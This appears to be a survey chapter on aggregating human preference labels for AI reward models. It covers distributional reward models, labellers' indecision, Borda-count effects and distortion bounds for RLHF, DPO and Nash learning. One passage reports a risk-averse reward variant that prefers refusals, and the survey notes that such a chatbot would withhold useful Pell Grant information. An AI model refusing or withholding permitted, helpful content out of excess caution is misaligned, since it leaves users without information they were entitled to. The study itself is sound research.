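A developer can't correct for hidden context without knowing where it matters. To detect this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. The distribution should be narrow where context makes little difference and wide where it makes a lot. A wide distribution would stay wide even with unlimited data, because its width reflects variation between contexts, not uncertainty from having too few labels.

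One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and assumes a normal distribution. (This σ is a number, not the logistic function used earlier.) The predicted choice share is

p(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve below x. With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1, a wins 76 per cent of comparisons. With standard deviations of 3, it wins 59 per cent. The model can therefore attribute a nearly even split either to similar means or to wide distributions. The other version is categorical. It assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities and calculates the chance that a draw for a exceeds a draw for b, counting ties as half. This allows for two separate peaks, as one might expect when a response is helpful and harmful at once. Both versions learn from the same pairwise labels as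 a standard reward model.

To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they calculate explained variance:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + mean of σ²)

The numerator of r² is the variance of the mean utilities across responses, and the denominator is that variance plus the average variance within a response. An r² of 1 would mean that the response alone determines its utility. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the pooled labels. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Pooling lowered r² for both models, as expected. The absolute values are less informative, since the categorical model's r² on the harmlessness labels alone is the same as the mean-and-variance model's on the pooled labels, which combine two criteria.

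A developer can also use the distributions to be cautious. The risk-averse variant scores each response by the utility it exceeds in 99 per cent of its distribution, rather than by its mean. For a normal distribution, this is about μ − 2.33σ. One test prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger standard deviation, so the refusal scored higher under the risk-averse variant.

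| Reward model trained on pooled labels | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The caution accounts for the whole improvement, since both distributional models did somewhat worse than the standard one when scored by their means. Caution is the right response to this disagreement because nobody wants a chatbot to be harmful in order to be helpful, but it would be the wrong response for the Pell Grant. The utility of that information also varies widely, and it is lowest for the students who find it a nuisance. A risk-averse chatbot would therefore tend to withhold the information, even though it has the higher average utility. The width of a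 distribution shows that contexts differ but not what they are, and a person who wavers can produce the same width as a population that disagrees.

The predicted choice share also treats the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, whereas in the framework both depend on the same context. Suppose half the labellers love long responses and half hate them, but everyone finds one long response clearer than another. Fitting comparisons between these and short responses requires a wide utility distribution for each long response. Independent draws from those two distributions would often rank the less clear response higher, although no labeller did.

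### Later distributional reward models

Research since 2023 confirms that ordinary reward models hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one kind of reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict labellers' combined helpfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5. For pairs of responses where no labeller rejected the majority's choice, the predicted ratings differed by 1.57 on average. Where labellers strongly preferred opposite responses, the predictions still differed by 1.34, as if there were a fairly clear winner. The researchers found the same pattern in Bradley–Terry models, even those trained on every individual label. Their own distributional model separated divided pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1).

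*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a later form of the categorical version, in which a language model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of ratings. Its best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2 per cent on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 per cent for GPT-4o, the strongest existing model in the comparison. Such benchmarks mostly measure how accurately a model picks the one response that their makers consider better. They don't test whether a distribution with two peaks corresponds to two groups of people.

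A more basic problem is that pairwise labels don't fully determine the means and variances. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predicted shares unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Neither change affects the explained variance, r², because the doubling cancels in the ratio and a constant has no variance. But labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the predicted shares unchanged, while changing the variance of the means and therefore r². The values of 0.89, 0.77 and 0.53 must then depend partly on how the network happens to generalise across prompts. The drop after pooling is probably real, since the same kind of network produced all three values, but the labels alone don't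 determine its size.

The remedy in this work is to also ask, about each response by itself, whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the answer is yes 84 per cent of the time for the first and 50 per cent for the second. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. With such anchor labels, the method outperformed the alternatives on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets with diverging preferences, both in modelling the labels and in the language models trained on the resulting rewards. The anchors in these experiments came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale depends on these models' judgements of what makes a good response. Asking the labellers themselves whether each response is bad, acceptable or good would tie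 the scale to the people whose disagreement the variance is meant to measure.

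## The case that one person's conflict is neither noise nor disagreement

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One would gain 20 years of life, while the other would gain 10 but has a young child. Someone choosing between them may care about both the years and the child without having settled how many years the child is worth. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this internal pluralism. One person judges by several priorities, each with its own authority, and may be unable to resolve conflicts between them.

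A label from this person does not fit either of the accounts above well. One treats labels as noisy readings of a single utility, but this person may not have one. The other treats labels as votes that come from rankings, but this person has not ranked the two patients. There is also no disagreement between people, because only one person is choosing.

### Separate sums for each option

A Bradley–Terry model reduces everything that bears on a choice to the difference between two scores. Flanigan and Si instead add up the evidence for each option separately. Let ω(j) be the weight of priority j, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let δ(j) be the amount by which that priority favours option a over option b, which is negative if it favours b. The evidence for each option is then

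s(a) = Σ ω(j) max(δ(j), 0)

s(b) = Σ ω(j) max(−δ(j), 0)

The total, r = s(a) + s(b), measures the strength of the evidence, and the difference, k = s(a) − s(b), measures its decisiveness. If r is below the strength threshold τ, too little is at stake and the person is indifferent. Otherwise, given a decisiveness threshold θ, the person prefers a when k is at least θr, prefers b when k is at most −θr, and is in conflict when k lies between those values. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that will hit either your mother or a thousand strangers.

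Suppose the person choosing between patients gives years of life and dependants a weight of 0.5 each, and that both thresholds are 0.25. In each of the following pairs, patient a would gain more years and patient b has more dependants. Both gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Gap in years | Gap in dependants | Evidence for a | Evidence for b | Strength | Decisiveness | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
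| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Prefers a |
| 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Indifference |

The difference is 0.10 in every row. In the top row, the person would need a difference of at least 0.20 to have a preference, but in the middle row 0.075 is enough. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. With the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations, which multiplies the difference by 10, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person chooses a in all three rows.

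In the full model, people can also report conflict or indifference. If r reaches τ, the probability of choosing a is the logistic function of 10(k − θr), the probability of choosing b is the logistic function of 10(−k − θr), and the remainder is the probability of reporting conflict. In the top row, the person chooses a 27 per cent of the time, chooses b 5 per cent and reports conflict the other 68 per cent. In the bottom row, the person always reports indifference.

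These states don't quite match the usual definitions, under which a small improvement to one of two equally good options settles the choice. In the model, raising the evidence for a in the bottom row from 0.12 to 0.17 changes nothing, because the strength is still below 0.25. The model also classifies an exact balance between two weighty considerations as conflict, even for someone who has a firm exchange rate between them and considers the options equally good. The model therefore describes how much weighs on each side, which can indicate that someone is unable to rank the options but doesn't prove it.

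### Random utility as a special case

If both thresholds are zero, indecision disappears from the model. The strength r no longer matters, and the probability of choosing a depends only on k, which equals Σ ω(j)δ(j). If every priority rates each option independently of the other, this sum is V(a) − V(b), where V is the weighted sum of an option's ratings. The result is a random utility model with one score per option, such as the Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's. Conversely, any such model can describe a person with a single priority, with each option's score as its rating.

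Flanigan and Si prove this equivalence for all random utility models based on such scores. When the thresholds are zero, the conflicted person in the top row and the indifferent person in the bottom row both become someone who leans towards a but deviates from that 27 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't show that real people have thresholds above zero, but a developer who uses the Bradley–Terry model to describe one labeller assumes that they don't.

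The equivalence also requires what Flanigan and Si call perfect separability, which means that how strongly a priority favours an option in one decision can't depend on other decisions. A concern for equality violates this. Suppose someone hands out two goods, one at a time, each to either a relative or a stranger, and gives a weight of 0.9 to equality and 0.1 to family. For the first good, equality favours the relative if the stranger will get the second good, and the stranger if the relative will. These two possibilities cancel, so only family affects the answer. The same happens with the second good, so a learner that relies on these answers will give both goods to the relative. By the person's own weights, that outcome scores 0.10, while giving one good to each scores 0.95. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the answers would favour the relative for any weight on equality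 below 1.

### Forced answers in simulation

Flanigan and Si then simulated indecisive people who had to choose anyway. Each decision involved five candidates with five features, and the simulated person had a true weight for each feature. A learning algorithm presented the pairs of candidates likely to be most informative and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the person's choices. When the person had a preference, their answers followed that model. When they were indifferent or in conflict, with both thresholds at 0.25, they followed one of three rules: toss a coin, follow the most important priority that could settle the matter alone, or pick the candidate who most resembled them.

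The researchers ran each version with 40 random sets of true weights. The errors in the learned weights were 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, compared with almost none when every answer followed the Bradley–Terry model. The habits other than coin tossing also left a recognisable bias. People who followed their top priority appeared to care about it more than they did, by 0.13 on average. When a person picked candidates like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards that person's own features in 35 of the 40 runs.

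| Habit when indecisive | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the most similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the utility lost by using the learned weights, as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the most that a single decision can lose, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. Typical decisions lose little utility, which counts in favour of the single-score fit. But the simulation measures utility by the weighted sum of all the priorities, and Flanigan and Si don't claim that a conflicted person prefers whatever maximises that sum. A small loss therefore shows that the learner approximates the weighted sum well, but not that it has settled the conflict as the person would wish.

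### Learning from reports of indecision

In a further simulation, people could say that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014. A learner that discarded the undecided answers still had an error of 0.34, as expected with less data and a biased selection of it. Even when people always chose and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the error after 100 questions was still 0.16.

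Reports of conflict help because they put both a lower and an upper bound on the weights. Suppose the learner doesn't know the weights and the answers contain no noise. In the top row of the table of patients, if a person who is never indecisive chooses a, the learner can infer only that the weight on years is above 0.44. If a person with a θ of 0.25 reports conflict, the learner can infer that the weight is between 0.32 and 0.56. Close calls reveal a lot about the exchange rate, but a forced choice hides that the call was close.

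Letting people report conflict and indifference separately made almost no difference compared with giving them one button for both. This is probably because the learner can usually infer the likely kind of indecision from how far apart the candidates are. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from a single "can't decide" button.

The advantage depends on favourable conditions. The simulated people follow the model the learner assumes and report their state accurately apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might overuse the button to avoid the effort of deciding. They also expect smaller gains if the learner doesn't select its questions. With the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided most of the time, the ideal forced choices worked better.

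### Hard choices and plural objectives

A person can have several priorities without being in conflict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that incommensurability, the paper's term for incomparability, is a relation among options and not among objectives. Stopping a genocide and eating a piece of cake serve very different objectives, but nobody finds that choice hard. The same is true in Flanigan and Si's model, where the priorities in the middle row of the table favour different patients and the person still has a preference.

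Wang also considers two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between them, while another may find them incommensurable, so that a small improvement to one bundle would not settle the choice. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both shoppers, so this difference can't explain why only one of them finds the bundles incommensurable.

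To explain how this can happen, Wang adopts an account by the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose that any weight on years of life between 0.35 and 0.55 is permissible, with the remaining weight on dependants. For the patients in the top row, permissible weights on years above 0.44 favour a and those below it favour b. If a slightly better prognosis raises the gap in years from 0.90 to 0.95, the threshold moves only to 0.42, which is still within the permissible range, so the choice is still hard.

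Flanigan and Si's model gives each person one exact set of weights and uses a threshold to explain conflict. In Wang's account, there is no exact set. This need not involve uncertainty or disagreement either, since a panel of ethicists could agree, with complete certainty, that several sets of weights are permissible and none is uniquely correct.

Wang disagrees with the minority of philosophers who hold that hard choices are only a matter of ignorance. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would probably remain hard. This suggests that ignorance of the facts isn't what makes it hard. Correct weights might still exist without the student knowing them, and Wang does not try to refute that view.

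### A test for indecision in choice data

The small improvement test asks what a person prefers, but it has a counterpart that uses only choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, start with the probability that one person chooses each option from each possible menu. They then ask whether a fixed preference could lie behind the variation, and they define three ways in which it might:

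- **Indifference:** the person has a complete ranking and sometimes chooses an option exactly when it is among the best on the menu.
- **Indecisiveness:** the ranking may be incomplete, and the person sometimes chooses an option exactly when nothing else on the menu is strictly better.
- **Experimentation:** the person has a complete ranking and chooses a best option most often, but sometimes tries others, and tries lower-ranked ones less.

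Suppose the person choosing between a post abroad and a life near an ailing parent could also take the same post with a slightly higher salary. Offered a choice between staying near the parent and either version of the post, the person chooses each option half the time. Between the two versions of the post, the person always chooses the higher salary. When all three options are available, the person stays half the time, takes the higher-paid post half the time and never takes the original post. Ok and Tserenjigmid use these probabilities as an example of choices that indifference cannot explain.

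One condition for indifference is that if a person sometimes chooses z over x, and sometimes chooses x from a larger menu containing both, they must also sometimes choose z from that menu. The person here does both but never chooses z from the menu of three, which violates the condition. The condition holds because someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between x and z, must also be indifferent between y and z.

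The corresponding condition for indecisiveness is weaker because it applies only if the person sometimes chooses the option over each option they choose from the larger menu. They never choose z over y, so the condition doesn't require them to choose z. The probabilities also meet the only other condition, which is that if the person sometimes chooses an option from a large menu, they also sometimes choose it from any smaller menu containing it. An incomplete ranking therefore fits, with y above z and x comparable to neither. Experimentation doesn't fit, because an even split implies equal rank, which would again put y level with z.

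This criterion is fragile because the conditions for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on which probabilities are zero. If the data consist of pairwise labels and the person once picks z over y by mistake, all the choice shares are positive and the data pass the test for indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that passing doesn't establish why the person chose as they did. Someone who chooses x over y 99 per cent of the time can pass as indifferent, although a clear preference with occasional mistakes seems much more likely.

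The Bradley–Terry model never predicts a probability of zero, so choices that follow it exactly are always consistent with both indifference and experimentation. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove a similar result for random utility models whose errors have a limited range. Such a model behaves like an incomplete preference, in which one option is strictly better than another only if its utility advantage exceeds that range. A random utility model can therefore fit an indecisive person's choices well.

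### Whether choices reveal implicit weights

The strongest reply to all this is that people do choose. Whoever gives the kidney to the first patient has put ten extra years of life above the child on that occasion. With enough such choices, one can find the weights that best reproduce them, and these are the person's weights whether or not the person can state them. The revealed preference theory of the economists Samuelson and Hicks treats utility this way, as numbers that preserve the ranking shown by a person's choices and aren't meant to measure a feeling. In practice, somebody also has to get the kidney, so any allocation rule will contain an exchange rate.

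Flanigan and Si's model gives the reply some support. It assigns every priority a weight, and they acknowledge that it treats all priorities as commensurable, including those that people regard as inviolable. Their simulated people have exact weights, which the learner recovers, so the simulations can't show that a conflicted person has no such weights.

The first answer is that revealed preference theory assumes completeness rather than establishing it. Wang describes three explanations for a traveller's choice of Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The traveller may prefer Lisbon, may find the cities incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily, or may start without a preference and form one by deliberating. The choice reveals weights the traveller already had only in the first case.

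Asking the same question again doesn't reliably separate these cases. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may pick at random and later reverse the choice. They prove that such a person will look less than fully rational to a learner, although the fault is in the question, which doesn't allow "incomparable" as an answer. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that the weights are real either. Some of Flanigan and Si's simulated people always picked the candidate most like themselves when indecisive, and the learner mistook part of that habit for their values.

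A defender can improve the reply by letting the weights vary from one occasion to the next, which explains even the choices about the post abroad. On half the occasions, the person's weights put the parent ahead by more than the extra salary can offset, and on the other half they put the post ahead at either salary. The person splits evenly between x and each version of the post, but always takes the higher salary when comparing the two versions. No one could tell varying weights from an incomplete preference by any pattern in these choices. Wang accepts the general point that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

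Implicit weights can describe what people do when they have to choose, and that may be enough to predict their next label, but it doesn't show that they endorse those weights. Flanigan and Si object that a forced comparison gives a choice made under conflict the same authority as a settled judgment. This matters more once developers train a language model on the scores, because strong training magnifies a score gap even if the gap came from someone who could not decide.

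## How far the learned score departs from average utility

Someone who cannot rank two options may have no utilities to average. The main studies of what pooling loses assume instead that every labeller has utilities on a shared scale. Even then, the learned scores can rank options differently from their average utilities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues gave no utilities for the example of the chatbot for college applicants, but suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 10 to the 20 per cent of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80 per cent. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so users as a whole do better if the chatbot mentions the grant. But only 20 per cent of them prefer that answer, so its learned score is lower. If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be better. Every label would stay the same, so no method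 could distinguish the two cases using the labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm given only anonymous comparisons, however many, always orders options by average utility.

Randomness in the choices helps a little. Suppose each labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. High-income users, whose utility gap is only 1, then choose the answer with the grant 27 per cent of the time, and its overall share rises from 20 to 41.5 per cent. If that gap were 0.1, the share would be 58 per cent, and the fit would agree with average utility. People with weak preferences answer almost at random, so their labels nearly cancel and people with strong preferences have more influence. But Shirali and colleagues show that, for any continuous choice model and at least two groups of people, anonymous labels don't determine which option has the higher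 average utility.

### Summaries that few people want most

Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups with different tastes in summaries.

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but the fit ranks it first because it narrowly wins both of its comparisons. Against the short summary, groups A and C each choose it 73.1 per cent of the time and group B chooses it 4.7 per cent of the time, which averages 50.3 per cent. The result against the long summary is the same by symmetry. Group B's utility gap is three times as large as that of A or C, but the logistic curve flattens, so B's choice share is only about twice as far from one half and the two mild preferences together outweigh the strong one.

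Shirali and colleagues call this effect mediocrity promotion. It is very weak in their example, where the lead is only 0.3 percentage points and a developer would need about 25,000 labels on one pair for that lead to equal one standard error. The size of the effect depends on how consistently people choose. Doubling every utility would make choices more consistent, and the medium summary would win 58.8 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. Halving every utility would make choices noisier and reduce that share to 47.6 per cent, and the fit would then agree with average utility. Neither change affects which summary has the highest average utility, so noisier labellers can produce a ranking closer to average utility.

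### Sampling that reverses the order

In the next example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups rate three responses. The groups give the first response utilities of 6 and 3, the second 1 and 9, and the third 4 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best on average. Labellers choose the first over the second in 49.8 per cent of comparisons, the first over the third in 57.5 per cent, and the second over the third in 52.0 per cent.

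Comparisons with the third response therefore help the first response more than they help the second. In the table, developers sample the first two equally often and vary how often they sample the third. The average choice shares include comparisons between a response and a copy of itself, as in the proof of the Borda theorem.

| Sampling share of the third response | Average choice share, first | Average choice share, second | Ranked higher |
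|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | Second |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | First |
| 33% | 52.4% | 50.7% | First |

The order changes when the third response makes up about 3.7 per cent of the sample, even though nobody's utilities have changed. Noise again affects the order. With equal sampling, the second response ranks first again if every utility is halved.

### A survey question on electric cars

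To see whether real opinions can produce such reversals, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The researchers divided respondents by political leaning into Republicans (45 per cent), Democrats (48 per cent) and people with neither leaning or no answer (7 per cent).

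The survey recorded one answer per person, not pairwise choices, so the researchers needed a model to estimate utilities. They assumed that the share of a group choosing an answer is proportional to exp(u), where u is the group's utility for it. If 40 per cent of a group choose one answer and 10 per cent another, the utility gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. They used these utilities to calculate each answer's average utility and Borda count.

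With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it came second or third in every group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, coming first among Republicans and second in the small unaffiliated group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between answers changed the Borda winner.

The analysis depends heavily on its assumptions. A person's answer about their own next car doesn't decide anything for other people, so it is odd to look for the answer that is best for everyone. The model also assumes that all members of a group have the same utilities, so it treats a split between Republicans and Democrats as disagreement but a split among Republicans as noise. One answer per person is not enough to tell whether that is right.

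The researchers also chose this question as an illustration. They report that the Borda count and average utility agree on most questions, probably because the groups often answer alike. Sensitivity to sampling was more common than disagreement between the two measures. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a different sampling distribution could change the Borda order in 306 (20 per cent) and the top answer in 136 (9 per cent). For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling weight was enough to change the order.

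A language-model experiment in the same paper also suggests that the departures are usually modest. The researchers relabelled 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses, giving each pair the choice of a simulated person who liked long, short or medium-length exchanges. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with average utility on 89.6 per cent of 17,104 test pairs, and a language model trained with DPO agreed on 67.4 per cent. Using only labels that all three simulated types agreed on, a method designed to recover average utility, raised the figures to 93.9 and 71.7 per cent. Most of DPO's errors in this experiment therefore had causes other than pooling.

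### The worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can get. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person with utilities u chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function. The parameter β measures how sharply choices respond to utility, not how strongly developers train the language model. When β is 4.6, a person choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the worse one about 1 per cent of the time.

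A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, a population gets half the average utility it could have had.

The bounds come from the shape of the logistic curve. For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the choice share exceeds one half by at most βd/4, because the curve is steepest at zero. It exceeds one half by at least (σ(β) − ½)d, because the curve lies above the straight line between its values at gaps of 0 and 1. At a β of 4.6, the two slopes are 1.15 and 0.49. Per unit of utility, a weak preference can therefore move the choice share up to 2.34 times as far as a strong one. In general, this factor is

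F = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below F. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which the labels give no information about which option is best. For example, suppose β is 4.6 and 1 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for option a and 0 for every other option, while the other 99 per cent have a utility of 0 for a and about 0.0043 for every other option. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so the labels for every pair of options split evenly. The average utility of a is 0.01, which is 2.34 times that of any other option, but a developer could only find a by guessing, and with many options the guess would nearly always be wrong.

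Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of F² for the Borda count, and so for RLHF without a penalty for drift. The Borda winner wins at least half of its comparisons on average, so its average utility is at least 1/F of its typical opponent's. The second factor of F comes from using the fact that the option with the highest average utility has a Borda count no higher than the winner's.

| β | Chance of picking the worst over the best | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for Borda |
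|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.34 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is large, Borda's distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. Its exact growth rate, somewhere between β and β²/4, is unknown. If people always chose the option with the higher utility, Borda's distortion would be infinite. The Pell Grant example suggests this, because the low-income students' gain can be any size without changing a label.

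Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves F exactly. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Even the mix with the highest average utility cannot beat the chosen mix, so the proof needs the factor F only once. At a β of 4.6, the guarantee is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

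The upper bounds for Borda and Nash learning hold no matter how many comparisons each person gives. If each person gives several, the lower bound still applies to every method that rarely picks an option that loses to every other option by majority vote, including Borda and Nash learning. A more elaborate method might do better by using the pattern in each person's answers.

### Staying close to a starting model

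The guarantee for RLHF gets much worse when the language model must stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c. For example, with a β of 4.6, 5 per cent of people can have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c, while the other 95 per cent have a utility of 1 for c, 0.22 for a and 0 for b. The average utilities are then 0.95 for c, 0.21 for a and 0.05 for b.

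Suppose the starting model almost never produces c and the limit on drift keeps it that way. Training can then only shift probability between a and b, and it should favour a, which has the higher average utility. Suppose also that developers sample c 99 times as often as a or b when they collect labels. Nearly all the evidence on a and b then comes from comparisons with c, in which b wins 5.9 per cent of the time and a wins 5.0 per cent. The fitted reward therefore scores b above a, and training moves the model towards b, even though its average utility is less than a quarter of a's. In a similar population with a β of 10, a's average utility is more than 300 times b's. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of both RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β in this setting. The distortion of Nash learning is still at most F.

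This case requires developers to collect labels on responses that the starting model hardly ever produces. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which developers draw both responses from the starting model itself. Nobody has determined how large RLHF's distortion can be under that condition, but it is at least about β for large β, because the lower bound for Borda still applies.

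All the results so far also assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If some responses tend to appear together, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β, even when labellers choose almost at random. They point to Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with the same Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. The theorem shows only that no general bound rules out a badly wrong ranking, not that Chatbot Arena's ranking is badly wrong.

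### Guarantees for groups

Responses that serve a population well on average can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this for chatbots that know something about their users. Their method learns from one comparison per person and varies the mix of responses according to the groups a user belongs to, which can overlap. With enough data, each group's distortion relative to the best single mix for that group is at most F.

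That factor can't be improved if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, but the distortion is much lower when it is informative. Suppose the members of a group would average a utility of 0.90 if each got their favourite response and 0.85 if all got the best single mix of responses, a shortfall of 0.05. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the method loses at most F − 1 times the shortfall. At a β of 4.6 that is 0.067, which implies a distortion of at most 1.09. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the model is free to produce it, the distortion approaches 1.

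One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. It measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. In the worst-served group, the method's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for serving the four coffees with equal probability. Nash learning raised average utility overall, but several groups would have done better with a random coffee.

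In a parallel test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played different personas and produced 1,497 sets of ratings for six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning. In both tests, the simulated labellers always chose the option with the higher rating, a limit in which F is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. The results were similar at β = 4. These distortions are far below the worst case, but the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample for groups with unusual tastes. The measurement also assumes that the same rating means the same utility for everyone.

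### Whether average utility is the right standard

Distortion measures a loss only if a developer should maximise average utility. Shirali and colleagues argue that, given the data, there is little alternative to averaging if one score has to combine several groups' utilities. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes no choice probability, so a sensible way of combining utilities should give the same ranking whatever the constants are.

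Maximising the utility of the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose one group has utilities of 4 for a and 2 for b, and another has 1 for a and 2 for b. The lowest utility is 1 for a and 2 for b, so b is better under this rule. Adding 10 to both of the second group's utilities changes no prediction about its choices, but the lowest utility is now 4 for a and 2 for b, so a is better. The average favours a both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only rules that pass the test are affine, meaning they are a weighted sum of the groups' utilities plus a constant. They regard weighting everybody equally as the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

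The argument covers only rules that score an option from that option's utilities alone. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count also passes the test but falls outside the theorem, because it uses the other options' utilities as well. Someone can therefore accept the whole proof and still prefer Borda. A critic of Borda has to object instead that its scores depend on which other options developers happen to sample, as the earlier example with three responses shows.

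The proof also assumes that only the constants are unknown. If the scale of each group's utilities were unknown too, doubling one group's numbers could change which response has the higher average. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by measuring utility relative to the noise in people's choices. Suppose one group chooses a over b in 99 per cent of comparisons, which implies a gap of 4.6, and an equally large group chooses b in 90 per cent, which implies a gap of 2.2. The average utility is then higher for a. But the second group might care just as much and read the responses less carefully. Using noise as the unit gives careful labellers more influence, whether or not more is at stake for them. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by assuming the same β for everyone.

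Average utility can also let a small group with intense preferences decide the outcome. In the Pell Grant example, that seems right because low-income students need the money. But averaging would also favour propaganda that a fifth of users badly wanted and everyone else found mildly annoying. Gölz and colleagues limit the problem by keeping every utility between 0 and 1, which is mathematically convenient but also a moral choice, since it means nobody's gain can count for more than 1.

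Even a developer who wants to protect a minority with strong preferences may be unable to measure how strong those preferences are. Shirali and colleagues describe a response that 90 per cent of people rate 1 and the other 10 per cent find offensive and rate −10. Everyone rates the alternative 0.5. The offensive response has an average utility of −0.1, so the alternative is better on average, as it would be for any minority rating below −4. But labellers would choose the offensive response in 56.1 per cent of comparisons if the minority rated it −4 and in 56.0 per cent if they rated it −10, so the strength of the minority's objection barely affects the labels.

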